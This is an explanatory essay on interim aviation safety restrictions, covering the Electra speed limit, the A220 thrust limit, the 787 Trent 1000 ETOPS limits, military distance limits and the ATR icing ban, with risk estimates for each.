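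On 12 April the Civil Aeronautics Board recommended that the FAA ground every Electra, but the FAA's head, Elwood Quesada, did not do so. *Electras in America* (1960), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported that the disagreement became public on 25 April, when the FAA also announced that airlines had inspected every Electra in US domestic service and found them safe. Quesada said the speed limits would stay until Lockheed had finished re-evaluating the design, and promised to order modifications or further limits at once if the tests showed they were needed.

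The Board seems to have had the better case on the evidence available that April, judging by a rough estimate of the failure rate. The Northwest aircraft had flown 1,786 hours in the eight months since Lockheed built it. TIME's *Boosting the Safety Margin* put the number of Electras in service at 115. If all 115 had flown at the Northwest aircraft's pace since the type was certified in August 1958, they would have logged about 490,000 hours. The true total must have been lower, because Lockheed delivered the aircraft gradually. Two wing failures in 490,000 hours is about 4 per million hours, twice the rate at which EASA's present guidance treats grounding as the only alternative.

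Under EASA's current table, the Electra could have kept flying until the end of 1960 only if a restriction had made it more than fifty times safer. Nobody could have shown that a speed limit would do this, because nobody knew why the wings had broken.

The clean inspections were also less reassuring than they seemed. The FAA had reasonably told mechanics to concentrate on the ribs inside the wing and on the elevators, but the structure that turned out to matter most was the one holding the outboard engines. The FAA's later history of the two accidents, *Lockheed L-188 Electra*, notes that a normal walk-round check could miss a broken upper engine mount because the engine did not droop.

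### 259 or 295 miles an hour?

News reports gave two figures for the second limit. The Press' *New Restrictions On Electra Airliners* (1960) reported 225 knots (259 mph). TIME reported 295 mph at normal operating altitudes, 105 mph below the usual cruising speed.

The most likely explanation is that TIME gave the aircraft's true speed through the air. The FAA set its limit in calibrated airspeed, which is the airspeed indicator's reading corrected for instrument errors. An indicator reads low in thin air, so an Electra showing 225 knots at about 8,500 feet would be moving at 295 mph. But that is a low altitude for an Electra. At 15,000 feet, where the Braniff aircraft was cruising, the true speed would be about 325 mph. Someone may instead have transposed the digits of 259, which is 225 knots in miles per hour. TIME used 259 when it reported the end of the restriction.

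### How a loose engine tore off a wing

On 25 March Quesada had also asked Lockheed to re-examine the whole design, and NASA, Boeing and Douglas helped. Engineers measured loads in flight, recalculated the wing's strength and tested three models in wind tunnels. They found two errors in the original design. Lockheed had not accounted for some of the loads on the wing's ribs, and the outboard engines twisted the wing harder in turbulence because they moved differently than it had assumed.

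The more important discovery was propeller whirl flutter, in which wobbling propellers shake the wing. According to the FAA, it appeared when engineers loosened the outboard engine mounts on an eighth-scale model of the aircraft in NASA's wind tunnel at Langley.

A spinning propeller is a gyroscope, so it moves at right angles to any push. If a gust tips the propeller upward, the engine mount resists, and the propeller swings to the left. The mount resists that too, and the propeller swings down, then right, then up again. Its hub travels in a circle, opposite to the propeller's rotation. On a sound aircraft the mount is stiff and the motion dies away quickly.

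A damaged mount lets the propeller wobble more widely, and the wobble damages the mount further. The Civil Aeronautics Board gives the wobble's normal rate as about five cycles a second, while the Electra's wing naturally twisted at about 3.5 cycles a second and bent at about two. As the mount loosened, the wobble could slow to about three cycles a second, close enough to the wing's own rates for the propeller and wing to amplify each other's motion. The air then fed energy into the motion instead of damping it. In tests, a first disturbance could grow into catastrophic flutter in 20 to 40 seconds.

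The danger depended on both stiffness and airspeed. An undamaged engine installation had a stiffness, or resistance to twisting, of 15.9 million inch-pounds per radian. At that stiffness, the wobble could not drive the wing below about 486 knots, which is 120% of the 405-knot design dive speed and far faster than an airline crew would fly. If damage reduced the stiffness to less than about 8 million, flutter became possible at cruising speed.

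Flying slowly helped because a slower Electra could tolerate a looser engine before the wobble developed. The Board's report has no matching figure for 225 knots. Even with the cause known, it is unclear how much more damage the speed limit allowed for.

### What weakened the structure?

The FAA and the Board give different accounts of this. The FAA history attributes it to hard landings. Pilots accustomed to piston-engined airliners would cut the power well above the runway. The Electra's big propellers then produced a lot of drag, and the aircraft dropped. Such landings were fairly common until crews learned a new technique, and some of the landings broke an engine mount. A few passengers had described the Northwest aircraft's last landing, at Chicago, as very hard.

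The Civil Aeronautics Board was less certain. Other passengers had found the Chicago landing normal. The Board doubted that an engine mount could have been badly damaged beforehand without investigators finding signs of it in the wreckage, and it thought the severe turbulence over Indiana was too weak to do the damage on its own. It considered unrecognised earlier damage to the wing, or to the wing and the outboard engine housings, the most probable explanation, but stated that the full sequence was "not established".

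The Texas crash is even harder to explain. According to the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1961), the aircraft was almost new, had no record of a hard landing, and was flying in smooth air.

This uncertainty matters for judging the restriction because a lower cruising speed does not prevent hard landings. Engine mounts could have kept breaking in 1960 while airlines obeyed the limit. The FAA also required a structural inspection after any reported hard landing or flight through severe turbulence, but this helped only if a crew noticed and reported the event and mechanics found the damage.

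### The end of the Electra's speed limit

Lockheed redesigned the engine mounts and housings and strengthened the wing. Its pilots then flew modified aircraft through 100 hours of take-offs, landings and dives. In the hardest test, TIME reported, they dived at 418 mph with an engine mount deliberately weakened, and the fatal vibration did not appear. Quesada lifted the restriction in early 1961, nearly a year after imposing it. Lockheed expected to finish modifying all 165 Electras in service by the summer, and the airlines preferred to keep to the slower timetable until most of their aircraft had been modified.

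Other Electras crashed during the investigation, but the Civil Aeronautics Board found no connection between those accidents and the wing failures, so they are not evidence that the speed limit failed. The FAA attributes no later Electra accident to whirl flutter.

That good result is only limited evidence that the speed limit worked. At 4 failures per million hours, 115 Electras flying as many hours a day as the Northwest aircraft would have suffered about one more wing failure between late March and the end of 1960. Even if the speed limit had no effect, there was therefore about a 40% chance of no further failures in that period. The true failure rate was probably higher, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but two crashes are too few to estimate the rate with any confidence.

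The wind tunnel tests are better evidence. They confirmed that speed mattered, as the FAA had thought, and showed why. They do not show that 225 knots was the right limit. The FAA appears to have chosen it by subtracting a margin from the suspected speed of the accidents, and in March 1960 it could not tell whether a 50-knot margin was enough. Quesada's general reasoning was sound, but he was more confident that the Electra could safely stay in service than his evidence justified.

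### The Airbus A220, 2019

The A220 is a twin-engine airliner that Bombardier of Canada developed as the C Series, so Transport Canada oversees its design. The American company Pratt & Whitney makes the plane's PW1500G engines, which the FAA oversees.

On 25 July 2019 an A220 operated by the airline Swiss was climbing through 32,000 feet over France when its left engine failed. The first rotor of the low-pressure compressor, a spinning disc made in one piece with its blades, had broken loose. It tore through the compressor casing and left through the back of the engine. The crew landed safely in Paris. French investigators asked the public for help and searched the countryside below the flight path, but the rotor was never found, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) findings in *Aviation Accident Summary ENG19IA029*.

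Two more Swiss A220s had the same failure on 16 September and 15 October, and Swiss briefly grounded its A220s after the third failure (AIN, *Air Baltic A220 Flight Diverts after Latest PW1500G Shutdown*, 2020). In *Regulators temporarily restrict A220 operations on engine failure probe*, Broderick counted three failures in three months.

On 25 October, Transport Canada issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive CF-2019-37* (2019), which stated that the root cause was still unknown. Early results suggested only that climbing at high altitude with high thrust "may be a contributor" on engines with certain thrust ratings. Transport Canada feared that another rotor might burst out of its engine and damage the aircraft.

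The A220 engine failures were more specific evidence than the FAA had about the Electra in 1960. Electras flew near cruising speed nearly all the time, so the wing failures near that speed could have been a coincidence. An A220 spends only a small part of each flight climbing at high altitude with the engines working hard, so failures that cluster in that phase point more strongly to something about it.

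Above 29,000 feet, crews had to keep N1, the speed of the engine's fan and low-pressure shaft as a percentage of a reference value, at or below 94%. The autothrottle, which sets thrust automatically, could exceed the new limit, so pilots had to switch it off before passing 29,000 feet and set the thrust by hand. They could use it again once steady in the cruise, but still had to watch N1. They had to report any time N1 stayed above the limit for more than 20 seconds. Airlines had seven days to change their flight manuals.

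Transport Canada was relying on several things. High fan speed had to be necessary for the damage, and 94% had to be low enough to prevent it. Pilots had to keep the engines below that figure during a busy part of the flight. The rotors also had to be free of cracks, or someone had to find any cracks in time. The FAA was addressing the cracks separately, through inspections of newer engines that it had required since September.

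### A fourth failure under the limit

The left engine of an Air Baltic A220 failed on 12 February 2020 during a flight from Riga to Málaga. The aircraft had levelled off about two minutes earlier after climbing from 37,000 to 39,000 feet, according to AeroInside's *Baltic BCS3 near Bordeaux on Feb 12th 2020, uncontained engine failure* (2020). The crew diverted to Bordeaux. The thrust limit covered this aircraft and had been in force for more than three months. The NTSB later confirmed that the first compressor rotor had again broken away.

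It is unclear whether the pilots had kept to 94%. The NTSB findings in *Aviation Accident Summary ENG20LA015* describe the engine readings as consistent across all four failures, but do not include whether the Air Baltic engine had exceeded the limit. If the engine had stayed within it, 94% was too high in at least some conditions. If not, the weakness was in relying on pilots to do by hand what the autothrottle normally does. The crack could also have started on an earlier flight. Any of these explanations would mean that the limit was not enough by itself.

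There was one failure in the next three and a half months, compared with three in the previous three months. Crediting the thrust limit with this drop would be a mistake, because inspections found two more cracked rotors, either of which might have become another failure.

### The fault in the A220's engines

The trouble began after Pratt & Whitney changed the software that sets the angle of the vanes in front of the low-pressure compressor. The change was meant to give more protection against surge, a breakdown of the airflow through the compressor. The new version closed the vanes further at high power, for instance near the top of a climb.

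With the vanes at the new angles, turbulent air from the tips of the third rotor's blades could pass over the opening of a duct just behind the compressor and produce a tone, as blowing across the neck of a bottle does. The sound made the third rotor's blades vibrate. The vibration travelled through the compressor to the first rotor, which had a natural frequency close to that of the vibration. The first rotor's blades bent more than the metal could stand, and a crack grew from the root of a blade until the rotor broke.

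New engines were the most vulnerable because the gap between their blade tips and the casing was smallest, which strengthened the effect. The gap widens as an engine wears in. All four failures occurred in spare engines supplied by Pratt & Whitney, within 300 flights of installation, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Turbofan Engines* (2020).

In that order, published in March 2020, the FAA required airlines to replace the software within 15 flights on engines with fewer than 300 flights and within 90 days on the rest. The new version restored the old vane angles, and the FAA estimated the cost at $170 an engine. When the NTSB published its final report on the Air Baltic failure in May 2022, the number of failures was still four. The new software is probably much of the reason, but the pandemic had also sharply reduced flying from March 2020.

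Transport Canada had therefore correctly identified one of the conditions for the failure, because high fan speed did help produce the tone. In its findings, the NTSB lists the thrust limit among the measures taken to make the vibration less likely. But it also names the software as a primary contributor, and the thrust limit did not change the software.

Regulators had a clue to this in October 2019, when the FAA's widened inspection order singled out engines with fewer than 300 flights since receiving the new software. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Turbofan Engines* (2021) repeated that criterion. Ordering airlines back to the old version in October 2019 might have prevented the fourth failure. But it would also have removed the added protection against surges on the basis of a correlation, so the hesitation is understandable.

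The A220 case partly supports the reasoning behind setting limits before the cause is known, but the limits worked less well than the Electra's, even though the FAA had weaker grounds for expecting the Electra's to work. The A220 limits were easier to defend because being wrong was likely to do less harm. A twin-engine airliner can reach an airport on one engine, and none of the four failures brought down an aircraft, whereas everyone aboard died when an Electra lost a wing.

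### From the pilots' hands to the software

The thrust limit stayed in force after the first software repair. In October 2020 Transport Canada replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive CF-2020-41* (2020), which kept the 94% limit, extended it to another engine model and required an inspection after a crew reported exceeding it. Mechanics had to examine the first rotor of each engine with a borescope, a small camera that reaches inside. The deadline was 15 flights, or four if the aircraft flew routes far from a diversion airport. Mechanics could skip the inspection if recorded data showed that N1 had not stayed above 95% for 40 seconds or more while the aircraft was above 29,000 feet.

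Transport Canada also recommended, but did not require, an update that would detect such events automatically and report them to the airline. It judged this more reliable than leaving detection to the crew. Under the 2019 order, a breach that the pilots missed could have gone unreported.

In July 2021 the FAA ordered airlines to install software by December that manages the rotor speed automatically and caps the thrust available for climbing. The engine's computer would then enforce limits that pilots previously had to maintain by hand.

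The original flight manual limit did not become mandatory for US airlines until 21 January 2022, when the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Canada Limited Partnership* (2021) took effect. That was more than two years after the Canadian emergency order and six weeks after the deadline for the software that made the pilots' task largely redundant. The FAA had put its own version through the ordinary procedure, with a proposal in April 2021 and a final rule that December. US airlines may have followed the limit voluntarily before it became mandatory. The FAA estimated the cost of the change at $85 for each of 42 aircraft.

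Pratt & Whitney removed the source of the tone by shortening the duct. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Turbofan Engines* (2022) requires airlines to fit the redesigned part the next time each engine goes into the workshop, at a cost of about $161,000 per engine.

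## How does keeping an aircraft near a landing place reduce the risk?

All four A220s that lost an engine in 2019 and 2020 landed safely, because each had another engine and an airport within reach. Over an ocean, the nearest airport can be more than five hours away, and the remaining engine has to keep running all that time. An authority that distrusts an engine can leave it in service but require the aircraft to stay closer to an airport. This shortens the period in which a second failure would be fatal, although it does nothing to prevent the first.

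### Extended operations

A twin-engine airliner is on extended operations (ETOPS) when its route takes it more than 60 minutes' flying time from a suitable airport. Its diversion time is how long it would need to reach that airport. New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission explains in *AO-2017-009* that airlines calculate this at cruising speed on one engine in still air, so a headwind can make a real diversion longer. At an assumed speed of 400 knots, a 330-minute limit keeps an aircraft within about 2,200 nautical miles of an airport, and a 140-minute limit within about 930.

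Airlines want to be allowed long diversion times because they can then fly straighter routes, which save time and fuel. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the safety of these flights depends on the risk of losing engine thrust, the risk of other systems failing during a diversion, and the distance to an adequate airport.

The authorities responsible for the design must first approve a combination of airframe and engine up to a maximum diversion time. The airline's own authority then decides how much of that time the airline may use. Under *AMC 20-6 rev. 2*, EASA's guidance on ETOPS, an airline that applies on the strength of its service record normally needs 12 months' experience before it may fly up to 180 minutes from an airport. To go further, it must already hold a 180-minute approval. Other equipment must also last long enough. For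 example, the cargo fire suppression system must be able to work for at least 15 minutes longer than the diversion.

Engine approval depends mainly on the in-flight shutdown rate, the number of shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours across the world fleet. US design rules generally call for a rate of 0.05 or less for diversions of up to 120 minutes, 0.02 for up to 180 minutes, and 0.01 (one shutdown in 100,000 engine hours) beyond that. EASA considers that a new engine type usually reaches a stable rate after 100,000 engine hours, and a derivative after 50,000. A manufacturer can also seek approval at entry into service through testing and analysis. Authorities keep monitoring the rate after approval, and if it worsens they should investigate and, if necessary, restrict operations.

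EASA's engineers use these data to judge whether "the risk of total power loss from independent causes is sufficiently low". That risk does not include cases where a single cause stops all the engines.

### The chance of losing both engines

If the engines fail independently, the chance of losing both on one flight is approximately

**(2 × r × C) × (r × D)**

where r is the shutdown rate per engine hour, C is the number of hours in cruise and D is the diversion time in hours. The chance that either engine stops during the cruise is 2 × r × C, and r × D is the chance that the other one then stops before the aircraft lands.

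If a twin-engine aircraft's engines just meet the strictest rate, 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, one will stop on about 1 in 5,000 flights with 10 hours of cruise. During a diversion of 330 minutes, or 5.5 hours, the other engine has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of stopping too. Multiplying the two chances gives 1.1 in 100 million flights on which both engines stop. A diversion of 140 minutes lowers this to 0.47 in 100 million. Both figures are somewhat too high, because they assume the aircraft is at its maximum distance from an airport throughout the cruise.

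Defense Daily published a similar calculation by the statistician Pierre Sprey. With 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours and a three-hour diversion, Sprey put the risk at 1.92 in 100 million. This appears to be the risk per flight, because the formula gives exactly that figure for a flight with eight hours of cruise, although Defense Daily presents it as the risk per hour of engine operation.

In the formula, the risk is proportional to the diversion time and to the square of the shutdown rate. Cutting the diversion time from 330 minutes to 140 therefore reduces the risk by a factor of 2.4, while doubling the shutdown rate quadruples it. The shorter limit can offset a rise of only about 54% in the shutdown rate. If the rate triples, the risk at 140 minutes is nearly four times what it was at 330. A distance limit is a fairly weak remedy for an engine that has simply become less reliable.

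The result is also far too low if the failures are connected. Sprey warned that the chance of losing the second engine rises considerably when the two shutdowns share a cause. The table compares three assumptions for the same flight. The figures in the lower two rows are invented to show the size of the effect.

| Assumption | Chance of losing both engines, 330 minutes | Chance of losing both engines, 140 minutes |
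|---|---|---|
| Engines fail independently | 1.1 in 100 million flights | 0.47 in 100 million |
| The surviving engine is 100 times more likely than normal to fail in each hour of the diversion | 1.1 in a million | 0.47 in a million |
| One shutdown in 100 has a cause that stops both engines at once | 2 in a million | 2 in a million |

Bad fuel could produce the situation in the last row, where a distance limit has almost no effect. The Boeing 787's engine trouble resembled the middle row, where the limit does reduce the risk, but the risk starts much higher than the formula predicts.

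### Two engine failures in Auckland

The Trent 1000 is one of two engine types fitted to the 787. Rolls-Royce designed it in Britain, and EASA oversaw the design. The engine was approved for diversions of up to 330 minutes, and Air New Zealand had permission to use the full 330.

On 5 December 2017 an engine on an Air New Zealand 787 failed while the aircraft was climbing out of Auckland for Tokyo. Less than 18 hours later the same thing happened to another of the airline's 787s as it climbed out of Auckland for Buenos Aires. Both crews returned safely. In each engine, corrosion had started a crack in a turbine blade, which then broke off. TAIC learned of six earlier cases worldwide. All eight failures had happened during take-off or climb, when engines are under the most stress and an airport is close.

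Rolls-Royce already knew about the problem with the turbine blades and was replacing them with a better design. Because the work would take a long time, it used a mathematical model to predict when each engine's blades would crack, and airlines removed engines before that point. The predictions were wrong for the two engines in Auckland. One was due for removal within 75 more flights, and the other could have stayed in service for another 192. Rolls-Royce then cut the permitted life of Air New Zealand's unmodified engines by 400 cycles, where a cycle is one engine run from start to stop. Air New Zealand voluntarily reduced its maximum diversion time to 240 minutes.

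EASA took a different approach, known as de-pairing. In December 2017 it ordered airlines to separate engines with old, corroded blades, because two such engines on one aircraft may fail within hours of each other, which makes the formula's assumption of independence wrong. A later version of the order, *Airworthiness Directive 2018-0139* (2018), lists 18 engines by serial number. An airline with two of them on one aircraft had to remove one before both passed their cycle limits, or within 20 flights if that was later. De-pairing makes a double failure on one flight less likely, but it does not prevent individual engine failures and may spread the bad engines over more aircraft.

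TAIC also pointed out that when a crew shuts down one engine, they must run the other harder. If that engine has weak blades too, it may fail before the aircraft reaches land.

### How a diversion could cause the second failure

A separate compressor fault in the Package C versions of the Trent 1000 made this danger much more serious. Rolls-Royce found that at high thrust, under certain combinations of temperature and altitude, airflow could make blades in the second stage of the intermediate-pressure compressor vibrate at their natural frequency. The vibration caused fatigue damage that built up until a blade could break and force an engine shutdown.

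The FAA explained in April 2018 that crews who lose an engine in cruise normally increase the other to maximum continuous thrust, the highest setting allowed without a time limit. On a long diversion, the remaining engine could run at that setting for hours, exposing its blades to the resonance. If those blades had already cracked, the engine would be even more likely to fail.

The shutdown statistics could not have shown this reliably, because they come almost entirely from flights on which both engines work, and most of the recorded hours are at ordinary cruise thrust. An airliner seldom flies for hours on one engine, so a fleet can build up an excellent record that provides very little evidence about how its engines behave in a diversion. For the Package C engine, r was larger in the second half of the formula than in the first, but nobody has published the larger value.

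Shortening the diversion may have reduced the risk more than the formula implies, because the damage was cumulative. If the danger in each minute grew in proportion to the time already spent at high thrust, the total chance of failure would grow with the square of the diversion time. Cutting the diversion from 330 minutes to 140 would then reduce that chance by a factor of about 5.6 instead of 2.4. This is only an illustration, since the real rate of damage depended on the conditions.

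### The orders of April 2018

The two agencies divided the work. The FAA restricted the aircraft, and EASA ordered inspections of the engines.

On 17 April 2018 the FAA published an order that took effect the same day and gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals. AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reported that it cut the maximum diversion time for 787s with Package C engines from 330 minutes to 140. The FAA called the order interim action because Rolls-Royce was still developing a modification.

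News coverage concentrated on the 140 minutes, but the FAA also limited the thrust that a diversion would require. In FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2018), sent to other authorities before the order, it explained that limits on weight, diversion time and speed would together minimise blade damage during a diversion. A lighter aircraft needs less thrust to stay level on one engine. The FAA therefore set maximum weights for the point at which an aircraft moved more than 60 minutes from an airport, and made them stricter for warm air and for icing. These were the limits for a 787-9 with the same engine version as Air New Zealand's:

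| Forecast conditions for a diversion | Maximum weight, no icing expected | Maximum weight, icing expected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard temperature or colder | 530,400 lb | 455,200 lb |
| 15°C above standard | 507,800 lb | 430,200 lb |
| 25°C above standard | 451,100 lb | 372,500 lb |
| More than 25°C above standard | No ETOPS flight | No ETOPS flight |

The permitted weight was 30% lower in warm air with icing than in cold, clear air. An airline might have to leave passengers, cargo or fuel behind, or choose another route. The FAA prohibited ETOPS altogether for three thrust ratings of the engine, which kept those aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport.

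The FAA replaced the order on 26 April, after Boeing corrected the weight tables. Most of the changes were small, and the agency considered flights under the original limits safe in the meantime. The new order, FAA (2018), also exempted aircraft if the second-stage blades in both engines had flown fewer than 300 cycles since they were new or refurbished. The original exemption depended on the engine's age, so an old engine with new or refurbished blades would not have qualified.

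The number of aircraft the restriction covered is unclear. The FAA put the worldwide fleet at about 262 aircraft with 21 operators. According to AIN, Rolls-Royce counted 380 Package C engines, enough for only 190 aircraft. The order also applied to aircraft with one Package C engine and one of another version, which may explain part of the difference.

EASA's engine order took effect on 20 April. *Airworthiness Directive 2018-0084R1* (2018) required mechanics to inspect the second-stage blades before they passed 300 cycles, and then at least every 80 cycles. If the blades had already reached 300 cycles or their age was unknown, the aircraft generally needed a recent inspection before its next ETOPS flight, whereas aircraft that stayed near airports could wait up to 50 days for one. If mechanics found a crack, the airline had to take the engine out of service, but could first make one ferry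 flight.

EASA also required mechanics to inspect one engine before the next flight if the aircraft had flown for more than 30 minutes below 25,000 feet with the other engine shut down or at reduced power. A crew might divert and land safely with the remaining engine close to failure, and might see no sign of it in the cockpit.

Inspections made it less likely that an aircraft would set out over the ocean with a cracked blade, and the distance limit reduced the time a new or missed crack would have to grow during a diversion. But the inspections effectively grounded some aircraft. AIN's *Trent 1000 Woes Continue for Rolls-Royce* (2018) reported that Rolls-Royce told the trade press only that the majority of engines had passed. AirInsight put the failure rate at nearly 30%. The FAA estimated the cost of the flight manual change at $85 per aircraft, while Rolls-Royce budgeted £450 million for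 2018 to deal with this engine and the Trent 900.

TAIC noted that the 140-minute limit also addressed its concern about the turbine blades, although the FAA had imposed it mainly because of the compressor. Like the Electra's speed limit, a distance limit can protect against faults that engineers have not yet found. The weight limits were more specific, since the FAA designed them around one resonance.

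### Extension, relief and new blades

The older Package B engines turned out to have a milder form of the same resonance. FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) listed 83 affected aircraft at seven airlines and said the agency might reduce their diversion time from 330 minutes to 180. The resulting order, published in the Federal Register (2019), took effect on 4 February 2019 and gave airlines seven days to change their manuals. No US airline flew these aircraft. Some 787s had a Package B engine on one wing and a Package C or the newer Trent 1000 TEN on the other, and the limits for both engines applied to them.

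Meanwhile, Rolls-Royce had redesigned the Package C blades. It began testing the new blades in June 2018 and issued instructions for fitting them that December. In January 2019, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2018-0084R2* (2019) ended the repeated inspections for engines fitted with them. According to Rolls-Royce's *Trent 1000 Package C ETOPS improvement*, the new blades also restored the full 330 minutes.

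The restriction ended gradually, as each aircraft received modified engines. In October 2019, the FAA raised the limit for aircraft that still had the old blades from 140 minutes to 180. Rolls-Royce published no calculation explaining why 180 minutes had become acceptable. By then, mechanics had been inspecting the blades for 18 months and reporting every result to Rolls-Royce, including inspections that found nothing, so the company presumably knew much more about how fast the cracks grew.

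The inspections also became broader over the same period. EASA revised them in October 2019, and the FAA adopted the changes in its *Airworthiness Directives; Rolls-Royce Deutschland Ltd & Co KG* (2020). Mechanics now followed the same schedule whether or not an aircraft flew far from land. They also had to check both engines after a loss of cabin pressure, which forces a crew to descend. Treating ETOPS flights differently had made sense as an emergency measure, because a second engine failure was most dangerous on those flights. But blades could crack on any route, and the distance limit was never meant to prevent cracks.

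Rolls-Royce reported in *Zero AOG milestone reached* (2020) that Trent 1000 durability problems were no longer keeping any 787 on the ground. It expected to finish fitting the new compressor blades to Package C and TEN engines by the end of 2021, and to start fitting them to Package B engines in late 2020. Engines were also easier to take out of service because so many aircraft were idle in the pandemic.

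### Did the 140-minute limit work?

No 787 lost both engines to these blade faults, but single-engine failures continued. On 10 August 2019, a Trent 1000 on a Norwegian 787 failed just after take-off from Rome and dropped pieces of turbine blade on the town of Fiumicino. The crew returned to the airport. The distance limit was irrelevant to this flight, as it had been to the two from Auckland. The FAA's 2020 engine order also mentions compressor blades that broke off and caused engine failures, but it doesn't give the number or dates, so it is unclear how many happened under the restriction.

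The absence of a double failure is weak evidence that the limit worked. If 190 aircraft each flew 4,000 hours a year and their engines just met the strictest shutdown rate, there would be about 15 shutdowns a year. Even if 1 in 100 of those led to the loss of the other engine, a double failure would occur only once every six or seven years. The 140-minute limit lasted 18 months, so there would most likely have been no double failure even without it.

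The better argument for the restriction is that engineers knew how the damage occurred. They could identify the thrust, temperature and altitude that made the blades vibrate, and calculate which weights would keep the surviving engine away from the worst conditions. The FAA lacked this knowledge when it limited the Electra's speed, and Transport Canada had only part of it when it limited the A220's thrust.

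### The F-22 and the V-22

The US military has used distance limits to reduce the risk from faults other than engine failure. In May 2011 the Air Force grounded its F-22 fighters after pilots reported symptoms of oxygen shortage, such as dizziness and confusion. It let them fly again that September without finding the cause, and the symptoms continued. In May 2012 the Defense Secretary, Leon Panetta, ordered F-22 pilots to stay near places they could land. A squadron that went to Japan that summer flew at reduced altitude and took the northern route across the Pacific, which has more airfields.

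These limits suited the problem because the symptoms usually left a pilot time to react. A pilot who felt unwell could descend to thicker air and land before getting worse, but a nearby runway would not help one who lost consciousness or became confused without noticing. In July 2012 the Pentagon attributed the symptoms to a restricted oxygen supply. A valve had kept the pilots' pressure vests inflated when they should have been slack, which made breathing harder, and an air filter had made it harder still. The Air Force replaced the valve, removed the filter and relaxed the limits in stages.

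The V-22 Osprey is a harder case because the crew cannot stay in the air if the gearbox at either rotor fails completely. The aircraft takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its two rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. A shaft links the rotors so that one engine can drive both, but it does not protect against a complete gearbox failure. An Air Force Osprey had such a failure off Japan in November 2023, and all eight people aboard died. The military grounded the type in December and let it return to service in March 2024, at first only within 30 minutes of an airfield where it could divert.

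The V-22 Osprey's 30-minute limit could save a crew from a gearbox failure only if sensors detected metal particles in the gearbox oil more than 30 minutes before the gearbox broke and the pilots turned towards the airfield at once. Pilots can't influence how long a gearbox lasts after particles appear. The crew off Japan received several particle warnings before the final failure but continued for a time instead of landing promptly, a decision that Air Force investigators named as one of the causes.

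The military paused V-22 flights again in December 2024, after metal in another gearbox failed during a flight in New Mexico, though the crew landed safely. When flights resumed, gearboxes with few flying hours had stricter controls than older ones, because impurities in the steel tend to crack a gear early in its life. The lasting fix is to install new gears made from steel that has been melted three times to remove more of the impurities. At the end of 2025 the Navy expected the replacement programme to run into the 2030s, which would leave many Ospreys flying with the older gears throughout 2026.

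The value of a distance limit depends mostly on how long the crew has to land after a problem starts. The 787 could fly for hours after losing an engine, and the F-22 pilot usually had minutes. The Osprey crew had the time between the first particles appearing in the oil and the failure. The Electra crews had almost no time, so even a runway directly below could not have saved them.

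## When is it enough to keep an aircraft out of certain weather or airports?

Some faults are dangerous only in certain surroundings, unlike the Osprey's gears, which can break anywhere. A wing that handles badly with ice on it is sound in warm, dry air, and a radio altimeter that picks up stray signals works normally away from the transmitter. The authority can then forbid flight where the fault is dangerous, without limiting speed, thrust or range. The FAA barred ATR turboprops from icing conditions in December 1994 and some low-visibility landings near new 5G transmitters in December 2021. The airport restriction is easier to follow because a crew can check a list before take-off, while ice sometimes forms where nobody forecast it.

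### Ice behind the boots

ATR, a French-Italian company, builds the ATR 42 and the larger ATR 72 for short regional routes. On 31 October 1994, an American Eagle ATR 72 from Indianapolis circled in icing conditions for more than half an hour, waiting to land at Chicago. According to the FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, it was descending to 8,000 feet on autopilot when it rolled without a command from the crew. It crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, and all 68 people aboard died.

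ATR wings have de-icing boots, rubber strips along the leading edge that inflate to break off ice. The certification rules covered cloud droplets averaging 15 to 50 microns across. The larger drops in freezing drizzle and freezing rain can form ice behind the boots, where nothing removes it. The American Eagle crew had set the flaps at 15 degrees while they waited. With the flaps out, the wing meets the air at a shallower angle, and ice can form further back on its upper surface. Once the flaps come in, a ridge of that ice can disrupt airflow over the ailerons, the hinged panels that roll the aircraft.

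Air normally pushes a deflected aileron back towards neutral. Behind an ice ridge, the force can reverse and push it further over, which engineers call an aileron hinge moment reversal. ATR pilots have to overcome this force by muscle power alone. On the American Eagle flight, the autopilot disconnected at about 185 knots, the ailerons swung abruptly, and the crew never regained control.

Whether a rule about weather could have helped depends on the cause of the accident, which American and French investigators disputed. The NTSB blamed the reversal partly on ATR, which had not fully told airlines what it already knew about freezing precipitation. France's investigation bureau, the BEA, replied that the airline had given its crews ample instructions about ice and that this crew's failure to leave it "led directly to this accident". A clear rule would have given pilots guidance they lacked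 if the NTSB was right, but another rule might have changed little if, as the BEA argued, the crew already had one and did not follow it.

### A ban that lasted 33 days

The FAA began with advice. By its later account, it told air traffic controllers on 10 November 1994 that ATR pilots should avoid long exposure to ice, hold at more than 175 knots, and get priority when they asked to leave icing. On 9 December it prohibited ATR flights whenever icing was forecast or reported, and gave airlines 24 hours to add the ban to their flight manuals. Pilots who met ice by accident had to fly without the autopilot, which can hide the early signs of a control problem.

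For an airline based in Chicago, the icing ban came close to a seasonal grounding. According to ATR's cold weather manual, a pilot can expect ice in any rain or wet cloud at 5°C or below, conditions that are common for much of a northern winter. Ramon Lopez reported for FlightGlobal that airlines in the United States and Canada had to move their ATRs to warmer places.

Meanwhile ATR hired the US Air Force to fly a tanker that sprayed supercooled water onto an ATR 72 behind it. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Aerospatiale Model ATR-42 and ATR-72 Series Airplanes* (1995) reports that droplets of the size the aircraft was certified for caused no trouble. With larger drops and the flaps at 15 degrees, ice formed behind the de-icing boots during a 17-minute exposure, and it could move the ailerons without a command once the flaps were retracted. The control forces stayed within the certification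 limits, so the tests did not fully reproduce what had happened over Indiana.

The tests also gave pilots a way to recognise the danger. Large drops left ice on the cockpit's forward side windows within 30 seconds, and ordinary icing did not. Crews could see this ice at least several minutes before much had built up on the wings.

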